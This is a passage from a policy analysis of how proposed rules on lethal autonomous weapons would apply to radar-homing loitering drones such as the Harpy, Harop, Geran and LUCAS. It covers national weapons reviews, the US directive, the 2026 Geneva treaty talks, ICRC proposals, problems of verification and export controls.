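The rules are less clear about when a state has to repeat the review. Loading a new signal library leaves the drone physically unchanged but changes what it attacks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and selects targets. The group did not settle the point, and at a September 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the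 High Contracting Parties*, France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished work. A state could therefore review the Harpy once, with a library of military radars, and later add an air-traffic radar to that library without another review.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, as those that select their own targets. Designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

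The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or signal for instructions. A Harpy without a datalink can't send that signal, but it could comply by destroying itself on schedule, if its navigation works.

The directive doesn't require the senior review for "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A LUCAS drone fits that description when it flies to given coordinates, but would not if its software searched for its own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive applies only to the American military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

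### How the Geneva talks ended

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report, which is not binding, defines autonomous weapons, sets out some prohibitions and lists measures for keeping the weapons under human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

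Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Such resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a government to a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

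The review conference opened on 16 November and ran through the night of the 20th. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that clearly favours a treaty, describes how the draft changed that night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

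The expert group has until 2028 to write the text, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. The ICRC's disappointment seems more justified, since the parties had already spent more than ten years on these talks and Russia or the United States can still veto a binding protocol in 2028.

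### What the main producers and users want

Russia told the September meeting that existing law is enough and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and it wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms. It praised the expert group's definition and proposed a longer mandate for the group, with separate subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law.

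Israel, which makes the Harpy, also opposed a binding treaty, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), a short news item that deserves less weight than the states' own speeches. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated its position just before the experts adopted their report. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty, that human control need not be constant or direct, and that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

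India wanted the group to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept, which commits it to very little. Ukraine's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, groups it with European and NATO states, but those states did not all want the same thing.

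JURIST reports that the main campaigners for a binding protocol were Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. They or others could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. The precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them harder to sell, but it would not bind the countries that make or own most of the drones described here.

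### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants two bans and a set of limits. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, which JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains as those whose effects users cannot foresee, because of either the weapon's design or how they use it. The second would cover weapons aimed at people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people.

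The proposed rules would let all other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. The working paper's examples are military radars, missiles, tanks and warships. It contrasts them with a civilian bus borrowed by soldiers, which could be a lawful target when somebody activates the weapon but a civilian object by the time the weapon strikes, because the soldiers have given it back. Since 2021 the ICRC has also asked for limits on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale these weapons operate, for restrictions on using them near civilians, and for a person who can supervise them and step in.

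The experts' December 2025 draft would have had states limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and keep the weapon inside "a defined perimeter". But it said only that states "should" do these things and gave no numbers, so a state that considered nine hours and 14,800 km² predictable enough could have claimed to comply. The limit on the number of attacks would also do little to restrain one-way drones, because a Harpy attacks only once and the draft did not specify whether a battery that launches 54 of them counts as one system or 54.

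Under the draft, states would also restrict the weapons to "military objects", a looser phrase than the ICRC's that could include an office block used as a headquarters. The ICRC complained in August that the next version had dropped even this restriction.

### Four drones under the proposed rules

The definition in the September report decides which weapons any future rules would cover. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the members understood it on the evening of its adoption. The test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If people choose only a class of targets and the system picks among them, it counts as autonomous. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation, the definition does not cover the system.

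The Harpy therefore counts as autonomous, since its planners choose a class of radar and its seeker selects the individual one. A state might still argue that it had sent its Harpys against one identified battery, which is a specific group. Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan foresaw this sort of loophole. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate said that an operator's assessment of the targets gets less reliable the longer the system operates. The battery may drive off during the flight and another unit's radar may take its place. The Harpy would attack that radar if its signal matched, so the planners would not really have chosen the target. The chairman's reading supports treating the Harpy as autonomous in this case too, though it is only a recorded understanding, not part of a treaty.

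A Harop falls outside the definition if an operator has to mark every target. Some analysts say that some versions can home on radars by themselves. If so, those versions count as autonomous even if their owners never use that mode.

A Geran with a working radar seeker would be in the same position as the Harpy, if the seeker can choose among several radars. If the device only records the radars' locations, the drone is a scout and the definition doesn't apply.

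A LUCAS flown to coordinates is not autonomous in this sense. The planned swarm software could change that, depending on what it does. If officers pick six missile launchers and the drones divide them among themselves, the definition would probably exclude the swarm, because the officers have chosen a specific group. If the officers instead tell the drones to find and attack any launcher on an island, the definition covers them.

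The table shows what four possible rules would do to each weapon.

| Weapon | Expert group's definition | Red Cross proposal | A person must approve each strike | Ban only on targeting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy without a datalink | Covered | Radars are permitted targets, but nobody can supervise the drone | Banned | Untouched |
| Harop | Covered only if it has a mode that picks targets | Limits apply only to such a mode | Allowed while an operator approves | Untouched, unless a mode targets people |
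| Geran with a working radar seeker | Covered if the seeker chooses among radars | Same limits as the Harpy | Banned, unless an operator approves by radio | Untouched |
| LUCAS flown to coordinates | Not covered | Untouched | Allowed, if approval before launch counts | Untouched |
| LUCAS that searches for its own targets | Covered | Could attack warships or missile launchers within limits, but not an office block | Banned | Untouched, if it attacks only objects |

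Whether the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover the Harpy depends partly on the mission. It would not cover a Harpy circling over an empty desert, but it probably would cover one searching a populated district for nine hours. The original Harpy would have more trouble meeting a requirement for human supervision. The December draft was more lenient on this point, because it let states ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" give it a self-destruct mechanism, which the Harpy already has.

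### Why two reasonable rules disagree about the Harpy

A rule that a person must approve each strike would ban the ordinary Harpy, but a ban on targeting people would still allow it. The approval rule concerns who makes the decision, so it applies whether the target is a radar or a rifleman. The ban on targeting people depends on what the sensor treats as a target. Its supporters object to a machine sorting people into those it may kill and those it may not, and they think software is especially likely to get this wrong. A seeker that matches radar pulses never sorts people, even though the weapon's warhead may kill the radar's crew.

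The experts argued over a version of the second approach in September. South Korea suggested adding the words "with lethal force" to the definition. Panama objected to any such limit because the law of war also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. New Zealand was cautious and thought "lethal" would have to describe what the weapon can do, not what happens in a particular attack. On that reading, a Harpy would still count because its warhead can kill. The December draft had already stated that using a weapon only to destroy objects does not exempt it, and the chairman's September summary also suggests this.

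Neither rule does much to protect a family living beside the radar. A ban on targeting people does not apply, because the drone is aiming at the antenna. Requiring a person to approve each strike helps only if that person has some way of knowing the family is there. If a Harpy with a datalink but no camera reports a matching signal and its bearing, an operator can satisfy the rule by pressing a button, without anyone having looked at the flats. Limits on area and time address this problem more directly, because they let planners study every place the drone might strike. For radar-homing weapons, such limits would probably do more good than an approval rule alone, as long as they included specific numbers.

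### Could anyone verify the limits?

A Mini Harpy looks the same whether its operator must approve the attack or has selected the autonomous mode, and a software update might add such a mode to a drone built without one. A treaty that banned only the *use* of the mode would therefore be nearly impossible to police from outside.

The September definition avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on what a weapon can do. An inspector would need to know only that a force's Mini Harpys could attack without approval, not how the force had used them. But many weapons might then count as autonomous, including camera-guided munitions with target-recognition software whose owners would say that a human stays in charge.

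Radar-homing drones are a comparatively simple case because hardware is easier to inspect than software. A drone with a radar seeker and no receiver for commands cannot receive an operator's approval after launch, whatever its software does, and an inspector could establish this by opening it. Inspecting a drone with a camera, a datalink and a small computer would reveal much less, because the same parts can send video to an operator or recognise a tank on their own.

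The size of the fuel tank could limit the search time, but only crudely. Suppose a treaty allowed one hour of searching at the end of a 200 km flight. At 120 km/h, the drone would need fuel for two hours and forty minutes. If its crew sent it to a target area only 50 km away, the same tank would let it search for two and a quarter hours. A limit in the mission file would be more exact, but inspectors would have to see the file and trust that the drone follows it. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep a requirement that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. France said afterwards that the final report was missing elements that included limits on such changes by the system itself.

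States have shown little interest in letting outsiders check any of this. The December draft provided for national investigations of possible violations but not for international inspections. Turkey's refusal to share source code is probably typical, and armed forces have good military reasons to keep target profiles secret. For the near future, the realistic goal is to preserve records that investigators can examine after a suspicious strike, not to catch violations in advance.

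### Export controls and copied designs

Governments can also restrict who gets the weapons. The main agreement on long-range drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among about 35 exporting countries. Its members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A Shahed-136 can fly up to 2,000 km, but its total weight is only about 200 kg, so it falls far below the 500 kg payload threshold. Members decide case by case on drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Russia belongs to the regime, but Iran, China and Israel do not, though Israel says it follows the guidelines.

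The December draft would have added little. Under it, states were not to transfer autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with the law of war. A Harpy can be used lawfully in a desert, so Israel could have kept selling it.

Controls on finished weapons also don't prevent copies such as LUCAS and, probably, the Shahed-131, because nobody needs an export licence to take a captured drone apart. Many of the components, such as phone modems, security cameras and model-aircraft engines, are just as hard to control.

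The radar seeker is a better place to apply controls. Dornier could build the airframe of the German drone but never a workable seeker, and a seeker is of little use without a library of enemy radar signals, which an intelligence service has to collect. But if the device reported in the crashed Geran-2 does guide the drone, Russia has already obtained a seeker without Israeli help. In that case, controls may slow down poorer states and armed groups more than large states.

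A seller keeps some influence after delivery because the buyer may need parts and upgrades. In the dispute over China's Harpys, American pressure on Israel came years too late to stop the sale but apparently stopped the upgrade. This influence lasts only while the buyer depends on the seller. China has since built a large drone industry of its own and supplied the mesh radios in Russia's Gerans.
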